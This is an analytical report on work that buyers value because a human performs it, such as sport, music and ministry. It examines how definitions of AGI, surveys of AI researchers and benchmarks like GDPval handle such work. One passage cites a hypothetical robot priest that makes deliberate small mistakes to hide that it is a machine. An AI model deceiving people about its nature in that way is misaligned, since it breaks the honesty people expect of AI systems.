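# Work valued because a human performs it, and its place in definitions of AGI

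## What is work valued because a human does it, and why does it trouble definitions of AGI?

Some work, such as professional running, has a price partly because a human does it. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot finished the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Thousands of people ran alongside more than 100 robots that day, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The robot was several minutes faster than the men's half-marathon record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the month before, as Jones (2026) noted in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*. A week later Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, averaging just under an hour for each half, about nine minutes slower than the robot. Connor (2026), in *Sawe smashes 2-hour mark setting record at London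 Marathon*, still reported the run as historic, because no man had won a marathon in under two hours before. The race also had 59,830 finishers, a record for any marathon, according to SuperSport's *London Marathon breaks record for largest number of finishers* (2026).

The London figures are limited evidence, because most of those finishers were running for themselves, which makes them closer to customers than to workers, and nobody had offered the crowd a robot race instead. Still, the organisers probably could not replace Sawe with a faster machine and keep their audience. Motorcycles have been able to beat marathon runners for more than a century, and people have kept watching the runners. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58, and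 then crashed into a padded barrier, as did several of its rivals. Robots will get better at stopping, but that will not put human sprinters out of work.

This matters outside sport mainly because of how people define artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely refers to an AI system that can match people at nearly everything they can do. Some well-known definitions are more precise and count a system as AGI once it does most or all paid work at least as well as people do. Running a marathon for prize money and singing at the opera are both paid work, so anyone who applies such a definition has to decide whether to include them.

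### Human-provenance work and its other names

This report uses "human-provenance work" to mean work whose buyers value, in itself, the fact that a human does it. Plumbing probably doesn't qualify. Households hire human plumbers today because no robot can yet do the whole job, and they would presumably choose a robot that could do it at a lower price.

Whether work is valued because a human does it depends on the buyer's attitude, not the worker's. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, an economics paper on how a society might phase out paid labour, point out that people get structure, purpose and meaning from their jobs as well as money. Some would therefore keep working even if machines were very capable, but their customers might not care who had done the work.

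Sport is the easiest case. Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess for decades. Yet the economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching bots. He says that a concert, similarly, is partly defined by having human performers, even if robots could play just as well. In religious ministry, a human may be essential to the service itself. A Catholic who goes to confession wants absolution from an ordained priest, which a machine could not give even if its advice were better.

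Care work belongs in this category only in part. A patient may not mind whether a person or a machine lifts her out of bed, but she may mind a good deal who sits with her afterwards. For luxury handicraft, Alex Imas (2026) borrows the example of Armani suits in *What will be scarce?*. He argues that machines could reproduce the cut and look of the most expensive ones, but people still make them because human involvement gives them their value.

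Economists have described this sort of work before, under several names that refer to different ranges of jobs. Korinek and Juelfs write of "nostalgic jobs", in which employers hire humans merely for being human, although machines could do the work more cheaply and effectively. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. The word "buyer" hardly fits judges and lawmakers, who hold public office. Defendants do not choose their judges, and people may want a human judge for reasons that have more to do with authority than with anything a customer enjoys.

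The word "nostalgic" is also loaded, since it suggests that the preference for human workers is left over from the past and will fade once machines are good enough. Korinek and Juelfs think it could fade. They argue that such jobs will survive only if people can tell the human from the machine, still prefer the human when the machine's record is equal or better, and have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for human services. They doubt the second condition holds for judges, because a well-calibrated artificial judge might be both more accurate and more humane than human judges, who are inconsistent and biased.

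Trammell prefers the term "human-intrinsic" goods. It applies to goods rather than jobs, and the human is part of the good itself. His main examples come from music and sport, so the category is fairly narrow in practice, and a judge would fit into it awkwardly.

Imas's "relational sector" is by far the widest of the three. He uses the term for the "human-intensive, provenance-rich, sometimes artisanal" side of economic life, in which buyers pay partly for a person's involvement. He stresses that it extends well beyond artists, to teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers, clergy, guides and hospitality workers. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began to put more baristas in each shop.

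Imas writes that in relational jobs the worker's judgment, attention, memory, warmth or presence is integral to the value. But judgment, attention and memory are abilities that a machine might have. A parent may want an attentive teacher without needing the teacher to be human. The relational sector is therefore broad enough to include both work valued because a human does it and work, possibly a great deal of it, that people currently just do better than machines.

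The difference in scope can make two economists look further apart than they are. In a reply beneath Imas's essay, Trammell objected that people are hundreds of times richer than they were in the Dark Ages and still spend a share of roughly zero on human performers. That is a fair point about performers. It tells us much less about nurses, whom Imas was also counting. (They do disagree about the future as well.)

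Definitions of AGI refer to work, so it helps to have a term that applies to work itself rather than to whole jobs or sectors. A nurse's shift includes hours of record-keeping that no patient needs a human to do, and other hours when some patients very much want a human nurse.

### OpenAI's definition and where it stands

The best-known definition that ties AGI to paid work is OpenAI's. The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't mention work that people want from humans, but read literally, the definition includes it, since people pay for football matches and tailoring. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, complained in Information Age in September 2026 that the definition includes "a value judgement" about what economically valuable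 work is. Work valued because a human does it illustrates her point well.

The wording still stands, as far as records from late 2026 show, although OpenAI now uses it less. It was unchanged in the charter in June 2026, and in September both Information Age and the blog Tech Trenches cited it as the company's current definition. But when OpenAI's chief executive set out five new principles in April, he repeated the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity without defining AGI (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). The company's public policy agenda of June 2026 refers readers to those newer principles.

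Journalists have sometimes misreported OpenAI's definition of AGI. Reporting on the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI "once defined" AGI as a system that can perform all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. The definition is still current, and its wording is "most", not "all". The difference matters greatly for work that people want from humans, because a system that cannot provide such work could still meet a definition that requires "most" work but not one that requires "all" of it.

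The term used to have financial consequences too. Willison has collected successive versions of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under one of them, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until AGI arrived, and an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had arrived. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an amended agreement in April. In remarks quoted by Siegler, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead.

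At the same briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The charter doesn't specify which work users should count, how to weigh it, or how much of it is enough.

### Denominator, coverage, threshold and labour share

Definitions of AGI differ in their denominator, the work they measure machines against. In OpenAI's charter, it is all economically valuable work. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", so its denominator is non-physical work. This excludes Sawe's work, but only because running is physical, and it still includes a chess grandmaster's.

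Coverage is the share of the denominator that machines can do at least as well as people. The threshold is the coverage that a definition requires for AGI. OpenAI sets it at "most", METR at "the vast majority", and Fortune's version at everything. Two people who both set the threshold at 90% may still disagree about whether a given machine has reached it if they use different denominators.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines. It is easy to confuse with coverage, which depends on what machines can do, but the labour share depends on what buyers keep paying people for.

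Wages can be high even when labour's share of income is low. Trammell gives the example of Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but have higher wages than they would if they were the only people on earth, because they can trade. Humans surrounded by capable robots could similarly earn a small share of a very large income.

The labour share matters to arguments about AGI because the natural way to weigh work is by what people pay for it. Suppose machines make most things cheap, and buyers spend the savings on human nurses and human tenors. Work valued because a human does it then makes up a larger share of all paid work, so the share machines can do falls even though no machine has got worse. Economists disagree about whether spending will shift this way.

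### Why the work is awkward either way

Suppose work valued because a human does it makes up a share *h* of the work a definition of AGI counts, and machines become as good as people at everything else. If nobody accepts a machine for the work in that share, machines cover 1 − *h* of the total. If *h* is 5%, they cover 95%, which meets a definition that requires "most" work but not one that requires "all" of it.

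Better machines can close other gaps in coverage but not this one, because no gain in ability makes a machine human. A system that could run any company and prove any theorem would still not be a human who ran a marathon in under two hours. If a definition of AGI requires machines to cover all work, a single tenor whose audience pays to hear a human sing would put AGI permanently out of reach, because of the audience's taste rather than any limit on the machine's ability.

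A definition of AGI can avoid the problem by excluding this work from the total it counts, but it then needs a rule for which work to exclude and a reason for that rule. Without such a rule, someone could exclude any job that machines do badly by claiming that people prefer humans to do it. If parents wanted a human teacher because pupils learned less from a machine, that would be a failure of the machine and should not be treated as a preference for humans as such.

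Work valued because a human does it troubles definitions of AGI partly because it is unclear whether a machine fails to do such work or does it but isn't hired. Korinek and Juelfs describe the machine as able to do the work. They say that "nostalgic jobs" might survive even if machines could substitute for every kind of human labour, and they imagine a robot priest that has more emotional intelligence than a human one and makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody realises it is a robot. Trammell describes the machine as failing to do the work. If the performers are part of the concert, robots have not put on that concert, however well they play. He suggests that one might therefore question the full automation of labour, or even rule it out, from first principles.

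Trammell's description seems better for work whose buyers care that a human does it. A parishioner who discovered that his confessor was a robot could fairly complain that he had not received what he came for, however good the advice was. But that would not show that the robot lacked any ability, and most people want the word AGI to describe ability.

How much this matters depends partly on whether the category includes much of nursing and teaching or little more than singing and competitive sport. It also depends on how large the category is and could become. At 1% of all work, it would affect few definitions' thresholds, but at 60%, AI could not meet even a definition that requires it to do most work. It also matters whether excluding this work follows from what a definition of AGI is supposed to measure or only accommodates a conclusion that somebody had already reached.

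## How do existing AGI definitions and tests treat such work?

Most definitions of AGI that refer to jobs don't mention work valued because a human performs it. Many of them require an AI to do only "most" work, while a few require it to do every paid task. Some surveys of AI researchers ask respondents to ignore the part of a job that depends on a human doing it. The question doesn't arise for definitions based on mental abilities, because they don't refer to jobs.

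### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his requirement that programs "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" and his measure of progress, the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson also wrote that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", so he seems not to have meant every job.

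In lecture slides, Nilsson took 22 examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, and asked whether machines could do them. Customers might well want a person for some of these jobs, such as marriage and family counsellor, home health aide and tour guide. Others on the list include dishwasher, proofreader and security guard. None of the 22 is a performer, an athlete or a member of the clergy.

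According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explainer *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson required only that machines be able to automate jobs, not that they actually replace the workers, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. This deals with jobs that employers are slow to automate. It helps less with marriage counselling, because someone still has to decide whether a machine is capable of counselling couples who refuse to see it.

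MIRI suggested making the test precise by listing economically important jobs and setting machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Exams like these would leave out the value people place on having a human do the work, even if no rule excluded it. For example, examiners would check whether a machine knew how to counsel a couple but would have no reason to ask whether any couple wanted a machine as their counsellor.

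### Definitions that require only "most" work

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) rather than AGI because they thought the term AGI would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040.

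The word "most" allows exceptions, such as priests and footballers, but how many is unclear. Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most", and whether it referred to most professions or to the professions that most working people have.

The choice between counting professions and counting workers matters for work valued because a human performs it. Sport, music and ministry contain many professions that each employ few people, whereas nursing and teaching are a handful of professions that employ many. If patients and pupils insisted on human nurses and teachers, it would greatly affect a count of workers but barely affect a count of professions.

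OpenAI's charter also allows for exceptions, since it refers to "most economically valuable work", as does METR's definition, which refers to the "vast majority of non-physical work". None of these definitions has an exclusion clause that sets aside work, or aspects of work, reserved for humans. One is unnecessary as long as such work is a small part of the total.

### Surveys that ask respondents to ignore it

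Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) based its definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on Müller and Bostrom's, but made it more demanding by requiring unaided machines to accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The questionnaire asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, so work valued because a human performs it could not block HLMI. It also told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that later surveys kept both instructions. The researchers also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when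 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The FAOL question has the same exclusion clause, with "occupations" in place of "tasks".

"Feasibility, not adoption" covers a hospital that is slow to buy a machine that works well. The jury clause covers cases where people would never accept even a better machine, because they want a human. In a half-marathon, for example, being human is an intrinsic advantage, since nobody would give a robot the medal. If we ignore that advantage, the remaining task is to cover the distance quickly, which a robot can now do better than any person. Similarly, if we ignore a priest's ordination, the remaining tasks are listening and giving advice.

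Counselling is harder to divide this way. If clients speak more openly to a human, the reason could be an intrinsic advantage of being human, or that machines are not yet good at putting people at ease. The wording doesn't specify which, so respondents have to decide for themselves.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey, run mainly in 2019, that used a different exclusion. It defined human-level machine intelligence (also abbreviated to HLMI) by the tasks in O\*NET, a US database of what people do in current occupations. Machines collectively had to be able to do more than 90% of those tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. Respondents were to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury".

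Grace and colleagues exclude an aspect of a task, whereas Zhang and colleagues exclude the whole task. A machine still has to weigh the evidence as well as a juror would under Grace and colleagues' clause, even though no court would seat it. Being unable to follow a trial at all would not count against the machine under Zhang and colleagues' clause.

"Legally or culturally restricted" also covers somewhat different work from "valued because a human does it". A law may require a licensed person's signature on a form when no customer cares who signs it. Audiences prefer human singers, but nothing restricts singing to humans, so a strict reader might leave a tenor's work in the denominator. The jury example doesn't settle whether such work counts as restricted, because jurors have no customers and serve because a court summons them, so a footballer would have been a more useful example.

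Readers can easily miss both clauses. Grace and colleagues printed their definition of HLMI without the clause in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues left theirs out of the main text. The full wording of both is in an appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper. Someone who read only the 2017 paper would reasonably conclude that the researchers were forecasting machines that could outdo people at everything, including jury service.

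The exact wording may not have affected the forecasts much. When Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys by the same method, the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2058, and the 2019 respondents gave the same chance by 2060. Yet "every task" looks much harder to reach than 90% of tasks. The two groups were different people, asked three years apart, so this is only weak evidence that many respondents were forecasting a general idea of human-level AI without reading the definition closely.

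### Definitions that leave little or no room

Some economists who write about work after AGI define AGI as machines that can perform every economically useful task more productively than people. Read literally, this includes singing to an audience that wants a human singer. Economists can consistently use this definition and still expect people to keep some paid work because buyers prefer them, but only if "more productively" refers to the result, such as the sound of the singing, and not to who produced it. The definition then implicitly excludes the value buyers place on having a human do the work.

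For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans were then paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. Their definition of these tasks excludes none, so the 99% question covers nearly all paid work. For AI systems working collectively, the median respondent gave even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50.

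Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave answers that the researchers counted as "never" for 99%, and six did so for 90%. The nine who thought 90% possible but not 99% may have been thinking of jobs such as priest or footballer, which are valued because a human does them, or equally of jobs that are just very hard. The published results don't distinguish the two. Five people thought AI would never reach even 50%, a view that has little to do with human-provenance work.

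A 90% threshold can also be stricter than it looks if it applies within every occupation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The definition makes no exception for work valued because a human performs it.

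The 10% allowance here applies to each occupation separately. Suppose that ministry counts as a primarily non-physical occupation and that parishioners insist on a human for a fifth of a priest's non-physical tasks. A system would then fail to qualify as AGI because of that one occupation, even if it could do everything that lawyers, accountants and programmers do.

This probably wouldn't happen. The forecasters were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and panellists could agree on that without considering priests. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone more loosely, as beating top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which would allow for a few missing occupations. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, expected agreement in 2050.

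### Definitions based on mental abilities

Other definitions avoid the issue by measuring a system's mental abilities instead of which jobs it can take over. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind sorts AI systems into five levels of AGI. In METR's summary, these run from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled humans. The DeepMind researchers argue for judging a system's potential and not its deployment, because deployment also depends on legal and social obstacles. An audience's dislike of robot singers would be one such obstacle. But the researchers also want tests to use real tasks that people value, including for social and artistic reasons, so the tests could still include work valued because a human performs it.

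In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues move further from defining AGI by jobs. They compare AI with a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency, and score it on ten broad mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. They treat whether AI can automate the economy as a separate question. People's preference for human performers could not affect an AI's score on an ability such as memory.

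Limiting a definition to "cognitive" tasks does less to settle whether such work counts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Hearing a confession is largely cognitive, but whether AI can do it still depends on whether the task requires the priest to be human.

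Limiting the kinds of work a definition covers can also leave out work valued because a human performs it. METR quotes a 1997 definition that required AI to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The industrial half of that definition includes little such work, since customers rarely need factory workers to be human.

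The definitions that refer to work compare as follows.

| Definition | Denominator | Threshold | Exclusion clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Human professions | Most | None |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Economically valuable work | Most | None |
| METR, AGI | Non-physical work | Vast majority | None |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Tasks | All | Ignore aspects of tasks |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Occupations | All | Ignore aspects of occupations |
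| Zhang and colleagues, HLMI | Tasks in O\*NET | Over 90% | Ignore whole tasks |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, scenarios | Tasks people were paid to do in 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations | 90% in every such occupation | None |

### A gap of 70 years under the same clause

An exclusion clause doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,714 gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

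This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that could beat people at every task should already be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was more than 60 years in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. In 2022 it was over a century, with HLMI forecast for 2060 and FAOL for 2164. The dates are getting old, but the gap is still some evidence of how people read such questions.

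Both questions have the same clause, so it can't explain the gap by itself. Respondents may have applied it less consistently to occupations, because it is easier to set aside the human aspect of giving advice than the human aspect of being a priest. This is a guess, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made respondents think more concretely.

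In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more possible explanations. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Or they may have taken FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines, although the question told respondents not to read it that way.

The second misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the survey can misread it this way, some respondents probably did too. Anyone who did could have counted customers' reluctance to accept a machine, which the clause was meant to exclude.

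The survey asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, which gives some evidence of what they had in mind. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O\*NET's job families. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth with 39, and that family includes designers and journalists as well as athletes and musicians.

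AI researchers seem to have named work like their own, presumably because they thought it was difficult. If human-provenance work were the main reason for the late FAOL dates, performers and athletes would probably be nearer the top. Some of the healthcare answers may reflect a preference for human doctors and nurses, but the categories are too broad to show it.

### What GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out

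Two prominent benchmarks try to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. Neither needs a rule excluding work valued because a human performs it, since the way tasks are chosen and graded already leaves out nearly all of it.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. Arts, entertainment and recreation is too small a sector to qualify, so GDPval leaves out professional football teams and opera companies. It includes nurses, but only for tasks whose result a model can produce as a file, such as a written report. GDPval can therefore test whether AI writes up a case as well as a nurse does, but not whether a patient would want AI at the bedside.

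The marking also removes provenance, because experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on about 71% of tasks in December 2025, and newer models are stronger. Blind marking is a good way to judge quality, but it hides whether a human did the work, which is what buyers of human-provenance work care about. For example, a perfect copy of a hand-stitched Armani suit would tie with the original.

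The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and audio production. It excludes work that needs a physical presence or interaction with the client, such as tutoring. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and newer models do better.

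Freelance clients who receive a file from someone they have never met are probably among the buyers who care least whether a human made it. A few may have wanted a human illustrator or a human voice, but the evaluators judge the deliverable, so the score wouldn't reflect that preference.

GDPval samples only economically valuable work that people can do on a computer and hand over as a file. A model could therefore score 100% without being tested on any task that someone pays for because a human does it. This limits what GDPval scores can show about progress towards OpenAI's definition of AGI.

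## How can one tell whether a job depends on a human doing it?

A buyer may care about the outcome of some work, the process behind it, or both. Most supermarket customers want to pay and leave, so a self-checkout gives them much the same outcome as a cashier. Taxpayers who switched from accountants to software also got much the same outcome by a different process. Professionals who insist that their work needs a human often confuse how the work is usually done with the result the customer wants.

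With some purchases, people pay partly for the process. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. So we can ask of any job whether buyers would value the work less if a machine achieved the same outcome, and why. The reasons matter because only some of them will disappear as machines improve.

### Reasons for wanting a human

Some of the reasons for valuing human work are aesthetic. The fourth movement of Mahler's Fifth Symphony sounds beautiful, but many listeners are also moved by the thought of his feelings for his wife, Alma, for whom he wrote it. A machine could produce equally beautiful music without any such feeling behind it. People may value hand-brewed coffee in a similar way, though to a lesser degree.

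Other reasons concern achievement. People like to see someone push against human limits, and they judge the result by what humans can normally do. That is why a marathon in just under two hours was historic even though a robot had run much faster a week earlier. It also helps explain why chess kept its audience after computers overtook the best players.

Empathy can mean either understanding what someone feels or feeling it with them. Software can already distinguish a polite smile from a joyful one, sometimes better than people can. But a dying patient may want a companion who is affected by her suffering, and a machine without consciousness can't offer this. A conscious machine might. Empathy is therefore a less secure reason for wanting a human than achievement is, because whether a machine could be conscious is unsettled.

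People may also think that a human *ought* to do something, regardless of what anyone prefers. They say this about passing sentence, firing weapons and making life-or-death medical decisions. Some argue that only humans are capable of real moral judgement, others that only a human can be held responsible. Others appeal to solidarity between a judge and a defendant who share the same rational nature. A rough way to tell a moral objection from a preference is to ask whether the person also objects to other people using a machine. Someone who prefers a human therapist needn't mind if her neighbour uses a machine, but someone who thinks machines shouldn't pass sentence will object whoever the defendant is.

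A moral reason for having a human do a job will outlast improvements in machines only if it doesn't depend on results. If we want human judges because they can explain their decisions, a machine that explained its decisions better would remove that reason. Humans may not be far ahead of machines at this, since doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often start with textbook knowledge and end with instinct. An objection unrelated to results could survive any improvement in machines, although the people who hold it might waver if the machines' results became good enough.

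Exclusivity is a harder reason to classify. Imas argues that people want things more when others want them and can't have them, and that human work seems scarce in a way that machine work doesn't. In his experiments, being the only copy added more value to a human-made art print than to an AI-made one. But people also paid more for an identical product when they learned that others, chosen at random, wouldn't be able to get it. Some buyers of human work may therefore just want something rare, and they might be equally happy with a machine-made print if a company could convince them that it would never make another copy.

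Preferences about how goods are made are much older than AI. Kysar's law article *Preferences for Processes* (2004) discusses shoppers who care about working conditions, environmental damage or genetic engineering even when these leave no trace in the product. He argues that physically identical goods are not perfect substitutes if buyers have strong feelings about how they came into being. He gives the example of a delicious piece of apple pie, which is a different thing to eat if you know that someone stole it than if it was a gift.

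Kysar gives three explanations of why people have such preferences. They may want to change how companies behave, they may get satisfaction from taking part in a market that reflects their views, or they may regard the purchase as a moral act whatever its effects. The motive matters for human work too. Someone who buys from human illustrators only to keep them in business might be content with a machine's drawings if the illustrators could live well without her custom. Her purchase isn't a clear case of human-provenance work, because she doesn't value human work in itself.

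### When the rules require a human

In sport and some religious rites, a machine can produce what looks like the right outcome without having done the thing at all.

The philosopher Suits (1973) explains in *The Elements of Sport* why this happens in games. Players pursue a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line first or getting a ball into a net. They use only the means that the rules permit, even though the rules forbid more efficient ones, and they accept the rules just so that they can play the game. For example, shooting a boxer in the head would keep him down for a count of ten, but it wouldn't win the match. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

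This makes it odd to say that a machine does a footballer's work more efficiently. Suits imagines a man, Jones, who is trying to get from A to C without passing through B, and to get there before Robinson does. A friend who tells him the road through B is quicker has misunderstood what he is trying to do. Someone who offers football fans a cannon that always puts the ball in the net has made the same mistake.

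But Suits's definition doesn't mention humans. It rules out a motorcycle in a marathon, but a robot that runs the whole course on two legs is using roughly the permitted means. To be playing a game in Suits's sense, the robot would also have to knowingly accept the rules for the sake of the race, and a future robot might do that. A further rule about who may compete keeps it out of the results, like the rule that keeps heavyweights out of lightweight boxing. That rule makes sense because of what spectators admire. Suits thinks that in sport, what the participants do must be admirable in some respect, and running fast for an hour is much more admirable in a creature that has to breathe than in a robot.

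Catholic sacraments have stricter rules about who may perform them. According to the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, only a validly ordained priest can bring about the Eucharist, the sacrament at the centre of the Mass. How well he does it doesn't matter. Catholic Treasury Network, a website on Catholic theology, explains that a wicked priest's Mass is in itself worth as much as a good priest's, and that even an excommunicated priest keeps the power to consecrate, though he sins gravely by using it. The Church ordains only baptised men, so a machine couldn't qualify however well it preached, and neither could most people. Being human is only one of the requirements for the job.

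This demand is also hard to measure from prices. A priest may accept an offering for saying a Mass for a particular intention, but the Code forbids any appearance of trade. The bishops of a province set the amount, and a priest may not ask for more.

A rule that requires a human to do a job doesn't always reflect what buyers want, so it helps to imagine the job without the rule. If football's governing bodies let robots play in the World Cup, many fans would feel they were no longer watching the same competition. But most customers might never notice if a government stopped requiring a pharmacist to approve repeat prescriptions.

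### Reasons that only look like a preference for humans

The pharmacist's approval is an example of work that people do because of licensing or liability. Companies and hospitals may keep a human in a job so that somebody can sign the form and take the blame. Such jobs can last a long time and pay well, but the customer is getting legal protection, which a change in the law or an insurance policy could provide instead. However, some laws exist because voters think a human ought to decide, as with judges, and those laws are partly evidence of a moral reason for having a human do the job.

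People may also take a human's involvement as a sign of quality. A patient may choose a human doctor because they expect fewer mistakes, and an investor may choose a human adviser because they don't trust the software. This looks like a preference for humans, but it should fade once the machine has a good record, at least among people who know about the record and believe it.

Sometimes people do the work because machines can't yet, or because a suitable machine costs too much. A household has little reason to buy a laundry-folding robot if it can hire a cleaner for less. In small trades, such as restoring old violins, developing a robot may never be profitable. Customers of such trades may say they value craftsmanship, and some do, but nobody has offered them an alternative.

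The last of these reasons is harder to recognise, because it would apply even if machines were better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could have drafted five contracts, but the person could have drafted only one. It therefore makes sense for people to cook, even if diners don't care who made their dinner, because people have what economists call a comparative advantage in cooking.

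In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to such jobs as computing power grows. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. In his model, replacing one unit of human work on a task takes *α* units of computing power, and *α* is higher for tasks that are harder for computers. If people do *L* units of the work and computers use *Q* units of computing power on it, the total amount done is *L* + *Q*/*α*.

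Restrepo then divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" work, which he suggests may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, unless the price of that work rises without limit, but it can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work. He shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay entirely with people because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

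Comparative advantage protects less work than one might expect. The number of people is limited and computing power keeps growing, so if cooking were a bottleneck, leaving all of it to people would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. Machines would then cook alongside people.

One can tell from a worker's pay whether her job depends on a human doing it. A potter in Restrepo's economy might keep her job for life even if none of her customers cares that she is human. But then, if replacing an hour of her work takes 50 units of computing power, she can't earn more per hour than those units cost, because a machine would be cheaper. If her customers want human-made pots, she can charge more than the machine-made version costs. The extra amount that buyers pay for a human-made or human-delivered version of the same thing is the human premium.

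Restrepo thinks that enough computing power might make up even for the lack of a human touch. He describes an AI system that works as well as the best therapists, knows its patient perfectly, is always available and never gets tired, and he wonders whether anyone would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If people would accept the AI in such cases, a task that seems to need a human is just one with a high *α*.

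This is fairly persuasive about medicine, where most patients mainly want to get better, but it doesn't work for a Mass or a marathon. *α* would be infinite for that kind of work, but Restrepo's model assumes that with AGI it is finite for all work.

### Two tests and their weaknesses

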